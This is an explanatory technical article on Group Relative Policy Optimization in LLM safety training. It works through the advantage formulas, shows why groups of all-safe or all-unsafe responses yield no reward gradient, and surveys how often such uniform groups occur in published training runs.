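# GRPO safety training when every sampled response is unsafe, or none is

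## How does GRPO turn a group of scored responses into a training signal?

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method for large language models. At each training step, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and a program scores each one. Training then makes the responses that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. Zhihong Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced the method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent.

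Developers have since applied GRPO to safety training, where the score reflects whether a response breaks a rule about harmful content. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as "widely used for safety alignment". *SafeGRPO* (2025) applies it to models that take images as well as text, and *RAPO* (2026) to models that reason at length before they answer. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) uses it on agents that call software tools, with one score for the whole chain of steps. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen team at Alibaba, 2025) reports training a 4-billion-parameter chat model against harmful prompts with Group Sequence Policy Optimization, a variant that still compares responses within a group. Most measurements of how GRPO behaves still come from mathematics, where a high score marks a correct answer instead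 of a safe one, but the formulas are the same.

### Sampling and scoring

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its output. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Sampling means drawing a response at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can yield a refusal on one draw and a harmful answer on the next.

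A group is the set of responses the current model gives to one prompt in one training step, and the group size, G, is the number of responses in it. Shao and colleagues used 64 responses per question. Safety work tends to use fewer. Chen and colleagues and the Qwen team both used eight.

Suppose a prompt asks for help writing a threatening letter to a former partner, and the model produces eight responses. Seven decline or suggest something better to do, and one writes the letter. That one is a violation, a response that breaks the safety rule being trained.

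Next, each response needs a reward, which is a single number. The simplest method is to use a binary classifier, often a second language model trained to recognise harmful text, that gives 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. One of the two rewards in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* works this way. A response gets 1 only if the classifier labels both the model's reasoning and its final answer "Safe", and gets 0 if either is labelled "Controversial" or "Unsafe".

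Rewards can also be graded. The Qwen team's other reward is a helpfulness score, capped at −5 for refusals and −10 for unsafe responses. Chen and colleagues' own method uses a continuous safety score from a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people would prefer. *RAPO* adds a score of −1, 0 or 1 for how the model reasons about the risk to a general score of −1 or 1, giving five possible totals. These choices matter because the spread of rewards within a group determines how GRPO behaves. The threatening letter example uses the binary classifier, with seven rewards of 1 and one of 0.

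### The policy gradient and the baseline

A reward by itself changes nothing in the model. The policy gradient is the step that connects the two. For each sampled response there is a direction in which to nudge the model's parameters that would raise the probability of that response fastest. A policy gradient method takes that direction for every response, multiplies it by a number that depends on the reward, and averages:

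$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \hat{A}_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_i is the i-th response, π_θ is the model with parameters θ, and the gradient of the log-probability is the direction just described. The multiplier Â_i is the advantage, which pushes the probability of the response up when positive and down when negative. Its size sets how strong the push is.

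One could use the raw reward as the advantage. In the example, that would raise the probability of the seven safe responses equally, and the threatening letter would become less likely only because the others became more likely. Averaged over very many samples, this update would point in the right direction. With eight samples it is noisy, because when nearly every response to a prompt is safe, the update mostly reinforces whatever wording the model happened to sample.

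Subtracting a baseline, a reference value for the prompt's usual reward, removes much of that noise without changing the expected value of the update, provided the baseline does not depend on the response being judged. Probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero over the model's own samples, and they still average to zero when multiplied by a constant.

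GRPO's baseline is the group's mean reward, which depends slightly on each response because every response contributes to the mean. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that this is harmless. In a group of G responses, a response's reward minus the group mean equals (G − 1)/G times the difference between its reward and the mean of the other responses. In the example, the threatening letter's reward is 1 below the average of the other seven responses, and seven eighths of that is 0.875. Subtracting the group mean of 0.875 from the letter's reward gives the same shortfall. Scaling every response's signal by seven eighths amounts to slightly lowering the learning rate.

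### Why the group mean replaced the value model

GRPO's group average replaces the value model used in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the established method that Shao and colleagues started from. The value model is a second network, trained alongside the main model, that predicts at each token how much reward the response will go on to earn. PPO uses this prediction as its baseline. The value model is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it adds heavily to memory and computation. It is also hard to train well, because a reward model usually scores only the finished response, and the value model has to learn from that one number what to predict at every earlier token.

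Shao and colleagues replaced the value model with the average reward of several responses to the same question. They also argued that a relative score suits reward models, which are usually trained on comparisons between answers to one question. The switch has some practical support. The research institute Ai2 reports in its training-code documentation, *Grouped Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, that a GRPO run produced a better model than an earlier release trained with PPO. It attributes the difference mostly to how that release's value model was initialized. This is one internal comparison and the explanation is Ai2's guess, but it fits the original complaint. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* gives the lack of a learned critic, another name for the value model, as a reason for choosing GRPO in safety training.

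Without a value model, GRPO has no baseline that is independent of the group's rewards. If a value model predicted 0.3 for a prompt and all eight responses then earned 0, each would receive an advantage of roughly −0.3, and training would make all eight less likely. GRPO uses the group mean as its baseline instead. In this case the mean is 0, the same as every reward, so every advantage is 0 and the rewards provide no training signal.

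GRPO also compares each response only with others to the same prompt. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) contrasts this with a set-up by Williams and colleagues, who sampled one response to each of 160 prompts and trained on the ten best and the ten worst. There, an unlikely harmful strategy can enter training if it scores well once among the 160. Under GRPO, a behaviour must appear in the small group of responses to its own prompt before the reward can strengthen or weaken it.

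### The standardized advantage, worked through

GRPO makes one more change to the reward after subtracting the mean. It divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - \mu)^2}$$

The group's mean reward is μ, and σ measures the spread of the group's rewards around it. The numerator is the mean-centred advantage, and the full fraction is the standardized advantage. Because of the division by σ, a reward scaled from 0 to 10 produces the same advantages as the same reward scaled from 0 to 1.

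The mean score for the threatening letter is 7/8, or 0.875. Seven responses score 0.125 above it and one scores 0.875 below, so the standard deviation σ is 0.331.

| | Each of the seven safe responses | The unsafe response |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 |
| Mean-centred advantage | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| Standardized advantage (σ = 0.331) | +0.378 | −2.646 |
| Standardized advantage with sample σ (0.354) | +0.354 | −2.475 |

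The update pushes the threatening letter down seven times as hard as it pushes any one refusal up. Advantages within a group always sum to zero, and here the seven refusals' advantages of 0.378 each balance the letter's −2.646. In this group, both pushes move probability from the unsafe response to the safe ones, and that part of an update is the safety signal.

Every token of a response gets the same advantage, so the letter's polite salutation receives −2.646 along with the threat. The two can be separated only by averaging updates over many groups, including some where a polite salutation opens a harmless reply.

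The table's last row reflects a difference between software libraries. Bay and Yearick divide the squared deviations by G, the population formula. The widely used open-source training library verl uses a standard routine that divides by G − 1, the sample formula. This makes σ slightly larger and every advantage in a group of eight about 6.5 per cent smaller. The factor is the same for all groups of one size, so a small change in the learning rate cancels it. With 64 responses, the difference falls below 1 per cent.

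The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The original paper's formula lacks it, but most implementations add it. verl and ModelScope's *trinity.algorithm.advantage_fn.grpo_advantage module* default to one millionth, and Ai2 defaults to one hundred-thousandth. When all rewards are equal, the numerator and σ are both zero, and ε makes the result 0 instead of an undefined 0/0. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo* gets the same result by skipping the division when σ is zero. In the seven-to-one group, an ε of one millionth changes the result by only about three parts in a million.

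### The other terms in the loss

GRPO uses the advantages in an objective inherited from PPO. The objective multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and clips that ratio to a narrow band around 1 so that one batch of responses cannot move the model too far. (Papers often call the width of this band ε too, but it is unrelated to the ε above.) Chen and colleagues subtract a KL penalty from this clipped part and add an entropy bonus, each multiplied by its own coefficient.

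The KL penalty grows as the model's probabilities drift from those of a reference model, usually a copy of the model from before training. The entropy bonus grows as the model spreads its probability over more varied responses. The two coefficients set the strength of these terms. Neither term depends on the rewards, so both can still change the model when every advantage in a group is zero.

Many training runs leave one or both out. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, set the KL penalty to zero. They argue that the penalty is meant to keep the model near text on which a learned reward model is accurate, and that a rule-based checker of mathematical answers doesn't have that limit. This argument is weaker for safety training, where the reward usually comes from a learned model. Another popular library, documented in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, also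 turns the penalty off by default, and the example configuration in RLinf's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* sets both coefficients to zero.

### Where σ causes trouble

The seven-to-one group gives GRPO a training signal because the one violation and the seven safe responses receive different rewards. With binary rewards and eight responses, 0.331 is the smallest nonzero value of σ.

When all eight responses are safe, or all eight are unsafe, σ equals zero and every response gets an advantage of zero. With a continuous reward model, σ can also be close to zero, because eight responses of nearly the same quality get nearly the same score. Dividing by σ then enlarges the small differences between the scores.

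## Why does a group that is all safe or all unsafe produce no gradient?

Suppose the model writes the threatening letter in all eight responses, and the classifier gives each a reward of 0. The group mean is then 0 and every advantage is 0, so the policy gradient for this group is also 0. Clipping can't change that, because it only alters the ratio that multiplies the advantage.

Eight refusals give the same result, because every reward is 1, the mean is 1, and every advantage is therefore 0. Chen and colleagues conclude that GRPO cannot distinguish the two groups from relative rewards alone. Eight refusals leave little to correct, but after eight threatening letters the model still needs to change, and the prompt contributes no gradient to change it.

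### Adding a constant to every reward

Both zeros follow from a general property of the advantage. Add the same number c to every reward in a group. The mean rises by c as well, so

$$(r_i + c) - (\mu + c) = r_i - \mu$$

The standard deviation σ depends only on these differences, so it stays the same too. Every advantage is then unchanged, whether or not we divide by σ.

A developer who finds a prompt that draws nothing but violations might try raising the penalty. On that prompt, raising it has no effect:

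| Group | Every reward | Group mean | Every advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight violations, penalty of 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Eight violations, penalty of 100 | −100 | −100 | 0 |
| Eight safe responses, no penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row equals another row plus a constant. If training used the raw rewards, a penalty of 100 would push all eight letters down a hundred times as hard as a penalty of 1. Subtracting the mean removes the part of the reward that all the responses share, which in a uniform group is the whole reward. This is convenient in mixed groups, because a classifier scale of 0 to 1 gives the same result as a scale of −1 to 0.

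### An exact formula for the update

For binary rewards, the size of the update has a simple formula that covers every possible group. Let k be the number of safe responses among the G in the group. Let s_i be the direction that raises the probability of response i fastest, which the policy gradient formula wrote as the gradient of the log-probability. (Statisticians call it the score, but it has nothing to do with the reward.) Average s_i over the safe responses, and separately over the violations. Bay and Yearick prove that one GRPO step on the prompt is

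$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_{\text{safe}} - \bar{s}_{\text{unsafe}}), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

The proof takes a few lines. With rewards of 1 and 0, the group mean is k/G and the variance σ² is k(G − k)/G². A safe response has a standardized advantage of (1 − k/G)/σ, which equals (G − k)/(Gσ). A violation has −k/(Gσ). Summing over the k safe responses and the G − k violations gives

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\left[k\,\frac{G-k}{G\sigma}\,\bar{s}_{\text{safe}} - (G-k)\,\frac{k}{G\sigma}\,\bar{s}_{\text{unsafe}}\right] = \frac{k(G-k)}{G^2\sigma}\,(\bar{s}_{\text{safe}} - \bar{s}_{\text{unsafe}})$$

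The fraction in front is σ²/σ, which equals σ. In the group with seven refusals and one letter, σ is 0.331. Each refusal has an advantage of 0.378, so the weight on the average refusal is 7 × 0.378 / 8 = 0.331. The letter has an advantage of −2.646, so its weight is −2.646 / 8 = −0.331.

The difference in brackets points from the sampled violations towards the sampled safe responses, so it is the safety signal for this prompt. The factor σ sets its strength. Without the division by σ, the same algebra leaves a factor of σ² instead. In a group of eight the two factors are:

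| Safe responses in the group | 0 or 8 | 1 or 7 | 2 or 6 | 3 or 5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength with standardized advantages (σ) | 0 | 0.331 | 0.433 | 0.484 | 0.5 |
| Strength with mean-centred advantages (σ²) | 0 | 0.109 | 0.188 | 0.234 | 0.25 |

When k is 0, the update has zero strength, and the sampled data also contains no direction from unsafe to safe, because the group has no safe responses to average over. A larger penalty cannot help, since it changes only the strength of the update.

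Bay and Yearick's formula covers binary rewards and the first gradient step after sampling, before the model has been updated. It leaves out clipping and the KL penalty, so for a mixed group it is only approximate on later steps. The zero result for a uniform group requires only equal rewards.

### On average, mixed groups carry the whole signal

If many prompts contribute nothing, one might expect the average update to be wrong. For the mean-centred advantage, it isn't.

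Safety training tries to raise p, the probability that a response is safe. The gradient ∇p is the direction in parameter space that raises p fastest. Averaged over all the groups of G responses the model might sample, the mean-centred update equals (G − 1)/G times ∇p. It therefore points in the same direction as ∇p, and is seven eighths as long when G is eight.

This follows from the formula above and two facts that Yang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *GradAlign*, derive for binary rewards. Averaged over the model's safe responses, s equals ∇p/p. Averaged over its violations, s equals −∇p/(1 − p). In any mixed group, then, the expected difference between the two averages is

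$$\frac{\nabla p}{p} + \frac{\nabla p}{1-p} = \frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}$$

The mean-centred update multiplies ∇p/(p(1 − p)) by σ², which is k(G − k)/G². Since k counts successes in G independent draws, k(G − k) averages G(G − 1)p(1 − p), so σ² averages (G − 1)p(1 − p)/G. The p(1 − p) cancels, and the average update is (G − 1)/G times ∇p.

Uniform groups contribute nothing to this average because their k(G − k) is zero, but larger updates from mixed groups make up for them. For a prompt with p = 0.01 and groups of eight, about one group in thirteen is mixed, and the average update from a mixed group is 11.3 times as long as ∇p. Averaged over all groups, the update is seven eighths of ∇p.

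The missing eighth comes from the factor (G − 1)/G, which appears because each response counts towards its own group's mean. *Dr. Kernel* (2026), a paper on training models to write code for graphics processors, derives the same factor for training over several turns. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) proves that a leave-one-out baseline, the mean reward of the other responses, is unbiased. It also notes that the group mean works equally well if the final average divides by G − 1 instead of G.

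Even with a perfect value model, nearly all of the expected safety gradient would come from mixed groups. If the baseline were exactly p, the probability of a safe response, each response in an all-unsafe group would have an advantage of −p, and such groups would supply a share p(1 − p)^(G−1) of the expected gradient. For the earlier example, where a value model predicted 0.3 and all eight responses failed, that share is 2.5 per cent. With eight responses it never exceeds 5 per cent, and at p = 0.01 it is below 1 per cent.

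### Why learning can still stall

An average over all possible groups is a poor guide to what happens to a prompt that the run visits only a few times. Chen and colleagues trained for 4,500 steps with nine prompts in each batch, which is 40,500 groups if each step used one batch. With a hypothetical data set of 10,000 prompts, each prompt would get about four visits, or 32 responses. If p, the chance that a response is safe, is one in a thousand, 97 per cent of such prompts would never produce a safe response during the run. The estimator would still be unbiased, because the rare prompts that did produce a mixed group would get a very large update.

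The true gradient is also small on these prompts. The first *GradAlign* fact implies that ∇p equals p times the average direction of the safe responses, so it shrinks towards zero as p does. When p is exactly zero, ∇p is zero too, and an unbiased estimator correctly gives zero because no small change would help. The underlying problem is that the model almost never writes a safe response, which is why GRPO's advantage is zero.

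The update is also noisier relative to its average when p is small. Bay and Yearick's simplest case gives the prompt a single parameter, so the difference between the two average directions is always 1 and only the strength varies. With mean-centred advantages and groups of eight, the standard deviation of the update is about a fifth of its average at p = 0.5, but three and a half times its average at p = 0.01. At p = 0.01, it takes about twelve groups, or a hundred responses, to bring the standard deviation down to the size of the average. A real model has more noise because the directions also vary from response to response.

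Training over several turns adds another source of noise. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compares GRPO with PPO on long dialogues. In its analysis, GRPO measures every turn against a single group average, while PPO's value model predicts separately for each state of the conversation. An agent that has already opened a malicious file has worse prospects than one that has not, and a single average ignores this. Under two simplifying approximations, the paper finds that this mismatch doesn't change the average update but adds variance at every turn. A badly trained value model also adds variance, so either method can be noisier in practice.

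Dividing by σ, by contrast, changes the average update. In *GradAlign*, Yang and colleagues prove that for binary rewards the average standardized update is still a positive multiple of ∇p, so its direction stays the same. But the multiple now depends on p, because it equals the average σ divided by p(1 − p). With eight responses, it is 1.86 at p = 0.5, 2.47 at p = 0.05 and 2.61 at p = 0.01, whereas with mean-centred advantages it is 0.875 at every p. Standardization therefore gives a prompt at p = 0.01 about 1.4 times the weight of one at p = 0.5. This is arguably good for hard harmful prompts, though it cannot help a group with no safe response.

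With graded rewards, standardization can also change the direction of the expected update. The *GradAlign* appendix gives an example with three equally likely responses that earn 0, 1 and 3, sampled in groups of two. These could be full harmful instructions, partial instructions and a refusal. The average reward is 4/3, so the true gradient makes the partial instructions, which earn 1, less likely. But in a group of two different responses, standardization always gives the better one +1 and the worse one −1, regardless of the gap between their rewards. The partial instructions get +1 as often as −1, so the expected update leaves their probability unchanged.

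### The claim that group-relative advantages are biased

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) appear to contradict the unbiasedness result. In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, they argue that GRPO gives correct answers to hard prompts too little credit and wrong answers to easy prompts too little blame. They analyze only mixed groups, on the grounds that uniform groups produce no update.

Suppose a prompt has a probability p = 0.05 of producing a safe response, and each group has eight responses. Every mixed group contains at least one safe response, so its mean is at least 0.125, and the average across all mixed groups is 0.149. Using the group mean as the baseline therefore makes advantages too low by about 0.1 on average. Yang and colleagues prove that, on average, this baseline is too high for any p below one half, correct at one half, and too low above it.

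There is no conflict, as the paper itself notes, because its theorem describes only mixed groups. Across all groups, the error in the mean averages to zero. In the example, about a third of groups are mixed, and their means are 0.099 too high on average. Nearly all the rest are all unsafe, with a mean of 0, which is 0.05 too low. Weighted by how often they occur, the two errors cancel.

The paper's formulas also give the average advantage of each kind of response, which makes it possible to follow the cancellation through to the update:

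| Response (p = 0.05, eight responses) | Advantage with the true baseline | Average advantage in mixed groups | Average advantage in all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | +0.95 | +0.831 | +0.831 |
| Violation | −0.05 | −0.145 | −0.044 |

A safe response to this prompt is practically always in a mixed group, so the last two columns match for safe responses. A violation is in a mixed group only 30 per cent of the time. In those groups, training pushes it down almost three times as hard as it would with the true baseline, and in the others it gets no gradient. Averaged over all groups, both kinds of response receive seven eighths of their true advantage.

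The shortfall for correct answers to hard prompts is therefore mostly the factor of (G − 1)/G. With eight responses per group, it is between 11.8 and 12.5 per cent for every p below one half. Because it barely depends on difficulty, a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it. The restriction to mixed groups matters more when a trainer discards uniform groups and samples replacements, because the batch then loses the zero gradients that balance the larger updates from mixed groups.

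Yang and colleagues also show that dividing by σ does not remove the conditional error. With p = 0.05, a safe response would have a standardized advantage of 4.36 if the baseline and standard deviation were computed from the true p. When they are computed from a group of eight, the advantage is at most 2.65, which occurs when the other seven responses are violations.

Their remedy multiplies each advantage by a factor that depends on how the prompt's success rate compares with a running estimate of the model's ability. It raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 0.9 to 2.9 points in all nine combinations of three models and three training algorithms. On the harder problems in one benchmark, the gain over plain GRPO was 3.4 points. They take this as indirect evidence of the bias. But the factor puts extra weight on correct answers to hard prompts, which could help whether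 or not the original weights were biased. They also acknowledge that the factor can't produce a gradient when every response in a group gets the same reward, because the advantages it multiplies are all zero.

### What still changes the model

A zero advantage removes only the reward's part of the update. All prompts share the model's parameters, so a mixed group on one prompt changes the response probabilities on every other. Training on a prompt about stalking might make the model more likely to refuse the threatening letter, even though the letter prompt itself contributed no reward gradient. The effect can also make the model less safe. Chen and colleagues train on harmless requests alongside harmful ones, and a greater willingness to help with the harmless ones could spread to the harmful ones. In Bay and Yearick's simulated training run, each of the 6,000 prompts has its own parameter,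 so these effects can't occur, and a prompt with p near zero gets no gradient until one of its sampled responses happens to succeed.

AdamW, which Chen and colleagues used, keeps a running average of past gradients, so the parameters keep changing for a while even after a batch with no gradient.

The KL penalty and the entropy bonus still act on the prompt directly. With every advantage at zero, what remains of the objective for that prompt is

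$$-\lambda_{\text{KL}}\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda_H\, \mathcal{H}(\pi)$$

Here π is the current model, π_ref is the reference model, 𝓗 is the entropy, and the two λs are the coefficients. Chen and colleagues work out which distribution maximizes this expression. They assume that the model can reach only a certain set of responses to the prompt, that all of them are unsafe, and that all earn the same reward. Written out as a sum over that set, the expression becomes

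$$\lambda_{\text{KL}} \sum_y \pi(y) \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) - (\lambda_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_H) \sum_y \pi(y) \log \pi(y)$$

Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to 1, makes log π equal to a constant plus α times log π_ref. The maximum is therefore

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda_{\text{KL}}}{\lambda_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_H}$$

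When both coefficients are positive, α lies between 0 and 1, and raising probabilities to such a power brings them closer together. Chen and colleagues set both coefficients to 1.0 in their experiments, which makes α one half. Suppose the reference model writes three versions of the threatening letter with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Taking square roots and rescaling gives about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. The most likely version was 90 times as likely as the least likely and is now about 9.5 times as likely. All three versions still break the rule, so the model breaks it in more varied ways but no less often. Chen and colleagues call this unsafe diversification and also measured it in training.

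The result depends heavily on the assumption about reachable responses. If the rarest of the three responses were a refusal, the same formula would raise its probability from 1 to 7 per cent, and the group would soon include a safe response to learn from. The entropy bonus spreads probability over whatever the model can already write and, as Chen and colleagues note, does not favour unsafe responses. Their theorem describes the end point of this effect, and a real run may stop well short of it.

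The formula gives different predictions for other settings:

| KL penalty | Entropy bonus | α | Where the remaining terms pull the model on this prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On, same coefficient | ½ | Towards a flatter version of the reference model |
| On | Off | 1 | Towards the reference model itself |
| Off | On | 0 | Towards equal probability for every reachable response |
| Off | Off | undefined | Nowhere |

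Without an entropy bonus, then, the theorem predicts that the model's distribution will not become flatter than the reference model's. A KL penalty alone can still do harm on a hard prompt. The reference model is usually the model from before safety training, so if updates from other prompts have made the threatening letter less likely, the penalty pulls the model back towards writing it. With both terms off, as in RLinf's example configuration, a prompt whose sampled responses are all unsafe produces no gradient. Only updates from other prompts can then change how the model answers it, including how varied its unsafe responses are.

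## How often do such groups occur?

How much a training run loses to uniform groups depends on how often they turn up. For a single prompt, the answer follows from p, the probability that one sampled response is safe. The G responses in a group are independent draws from the same model, so all of them are safe with probability p^G and all of them are unsafe with probability (1 − p)^G. Adding the two gives the probability of a uniform group:

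$$P(\text{uniform}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The remainder is the probability of a mixed group, given by Chen and colleagues' first theorem. The table shows results for groups of 8 and 16. The violation rate v is 1 − p.

| Violation rate | All safe, G = 8 | Mixed, G = 8 | All unsafe, G = 8 | All safe, G = 16 | Mixed, G = 16 | All unsafe, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0% | 98.4% | 1.6% | 0% |
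| 1% | 92.3% | 7.7% | 0% | 85.1% | 14.9% | 0% |
| 5% | 66.3% | 33.7% | 0% | 44.0% | 56.0% | 0% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 99.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 95% | 0% | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% | 56.0% | 44.0% |
| 99% | 0% | 7.7% | 92.3% | 0% | 14.9% | 85.1% |

The formula treats safe and unsafe responses alike, so the share of mixed groups is the same whether 5 or 95 per cent of responses are unsafe. At 5 per cent, virtually all uniform groups contain only safe responses, while at 95 per cent about two-thirds of groups of eight contain only unsafe ones.

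Sampling a group of 16 takes twice as much compute as sampling a group of eight. When violations are rare, the larger group is no more likely to contain one than two groups of eight together. At a violation rate of 0.1 per cent, 16 responses contain at least one violation 1.6 per cent of the time, whether the trainer puts them in one group or two.

### Why the average violation rate misleads

A developer often knows only an average, such as the share of all responses to harmful prompts that break the rule. Putting that average into the formula underestimates the share of uniform groups, sometimes by a wide margin. Suppose half the prompts in a training set have a violation rate of 2 per cent and the other half 98 per cent. The average is 50 per cent, and the formula then gives a share of 0.8 per cent for groups of eight. The true share is 85 per cent, because most groups from either kind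 of prompt are uniform.

The curve p^G + (1 − p)^G is high at both ends and low in the middle. It is convex because its second derivative, G(G − 1)[p^(G−2) + (1 − p)^(G−2)], is never negative. By Jensen's inequality, its average over many values of p is therefore at least as large as its value at the average p. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, apply this to GRPO and show that the gap between the two grows with the variance of p across prompts. With two responses per group, the gap is exactly twice the variance.

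They also estimated p for individual prompts at the start of a run with groups of two, using Qwen3.5-9B and prompts from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The model never solved 57.5 per cent of the prompts and always solved 22.5 per cent. If every prompt had the average p of 0.325, 56 per cent of groups would be uniform, but the prompt-by-prompt estimates give 90 per cent.

Some of that clustering may be sampling noise. A prompt with a true p of 0.3 fails two out of two attempts about half the time, so estimates from only a few responses are 0 or 1 too often. Because the curve is convex, these errors raise the computed rate.

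### Rates in safety training

Chen and colleagues trained models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families on harmful prompts with standard GRPO and a binary safety reward, and found that half of the eight-response groups were entirely unsafe. If every prompt had the same violation rate, that rate would have to be 92 per cent to produce this result.

The average violation rate can be lower if unsafe responses cluster on certain prompts. In one of their later runs, on Qwen3-8B with a modified GRPO that trained only on the most contrasting responses, 24 per cent of responses to harmful prompts were safe. If every prompt had the same 76 per cent violation rate, only 11 per cent of groups would be entirely unsafe. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different runs, but the gap is in the direction that Jensen's inequality predicts.

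Half is probably not typical of safety training, because the figure comes from prompts that the models handled badly. A model that already refuses most harmful requests would produce mainly all-safe groups on the same prompts.

### Rates in mathematics

Nie and colleagues logged 800 groups of four responses from one 200-step run on GSM8K. Every response was wrong in 54.75 per cent of the groups and right in 14.5 per cent, so 69.25 per cent were uniform. The formula gives a uniform share of 32 per cent at the untrained model's average accuracy of about 25 per cent. The logged share was often above 75 per cent early in training and stayed near 70 per cent to the end.

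The trainer cut every answer off at 256 tokens, an unusual limit that may have inflated these numbers. In a separate test on 200 questions with a limit of 512 tokens, the same untrained model answered 81 per cent correctly. Many of the all-wrong groups may therefore have contained unfinished answers, and a longer limit could have made those groups mixed or all correct.

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports results from training six Qwen2.5 models with groups of eight responses. The share of uniform groups ranged from 28 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter model to 45 per cent for the 0.5-billion-parameter model. For a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, it was 40 per cent, with 24.8 per cent of groups all wrong and 15.2 per cent all right.

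That rate is surprisingly high for these problems. He et al. had chosen 500 problems that the same 1.5-billion-parameter model solved between 30 and 50 per cent of the time, and for p in that range the formula predicts that at most 6 per cent of groups of eight will be uniform. Training can explain the all-right groups, since p rises as the model improves. But it should have made all-wrong groups rarer, so many of the problems were probably harder under training conditions than in the selection test. A developer who selects harmful prompts with a middling violation rate could also find that the rate is different during training.

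Bay and Yearick used a much larger sample, though not from a training run. Big-Math contains 215,608 problems, each with a record of how often Llama-3.1-8B solved it in 64 attempts. Applying the formula to each problem gives 59 per cent uniform groups at G = 4, 44 per cent at 8, 32 per cent at 16, 23 per cent at 32 and 17 per cent at 64. To check this without the formula, they drew groups of eight from the recorded attempts and found that 43 per cent were uniform.

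The rate of uniform groups falls slowly as groups get larger because 11.2 per cent of the problems have a recorded solve rate of exactly 0 or 1. Bay and Yearick describe these problems as uniform at every group size. That is true of the recorded rates, but some of the true rates must be slightly above 0 or below 1. A problem with a true solve rate of 1 per cent fails all 64 attempts 53 per cent of the time, and a larger group would sometimes include a success.

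Some problems still produce uniform groups when sampled much more heavily. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 problems on which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was always right or always wrong in 512 attempts. During GRPO training on these problems, the advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the update, as expected from the formulas for a uniform group.

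Repeated visits to the same prompts make the problem less severe. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) followed 156 slow-improving mathematics prompts through five training runs with groups of eight, and each prompt produced a mixed group in at least one run. Hard prompts averaged 2.14 mixed groups per run, against 3.13 for prompts the model learned and 5.26 for easy ones. But 35 of the 156 had at least as many mixed groups as the average learned prompt and still improved slowly. A shortage of mixed groups therefore explains only part of why hard prompts improve slowly.

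### Rates in agent training

Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to call software tools for single requests and a 4-billion-parameter model to do so in longer conversations. In both cases, only about 20 per cent of prompts produced groups with differing rewards, even though they had filtered the training data beforehand. For the single requests, the filter removed prompts that were too easy or too hard.

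*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent that operates a phone from screenshots. Some of its tasks resemble safety training, because something has covered or altered the screen and the agent should go back or stop. The reward for a tap depends on its distance from the target, but the reward for stopping is nearly all or nothing. Responses to the same screen therefore often earn the same reward.

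During this training, the share of advantages smaller than 0.01 in size rose from 14 to 48 per cent. Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to the policy becoming more deterministic, which makes groups with all-zero or all-one rewards common. A response also gets an advantage of zero when its reward equals the average of a group with differing rewards, so the 48 per cent is not the share of uniform groups.

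### The Advantage Collapse Rate

He and colleagues measure the share of uniform groups with the Advantage Collapse Rate, which a trainer can log at every step. It is the fraction of groups in a batch whose reward standard deviation is below a small threshold, typically one millionth. GRPO already computes each group's standard deviation, so the measure adds almost no computation. The paper sometimes refers to collapsed batches, but the rate is calculated over groups.

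To find out whether the rate predicts how a run will end, they trained 245 configurations, combining five model sizes, seven levels of problem difficulty and seven group sizes. They averaged the rate over the first 100 of 500 steps and compared it with the final score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The correlation was −0.785. A straight line through the points accounts for 62 per cent of the variation in final accuracy (R² = 0.617):

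$$\text{final accuracy} = 51.4 - 29.6 \times \text{collapse rate}$$

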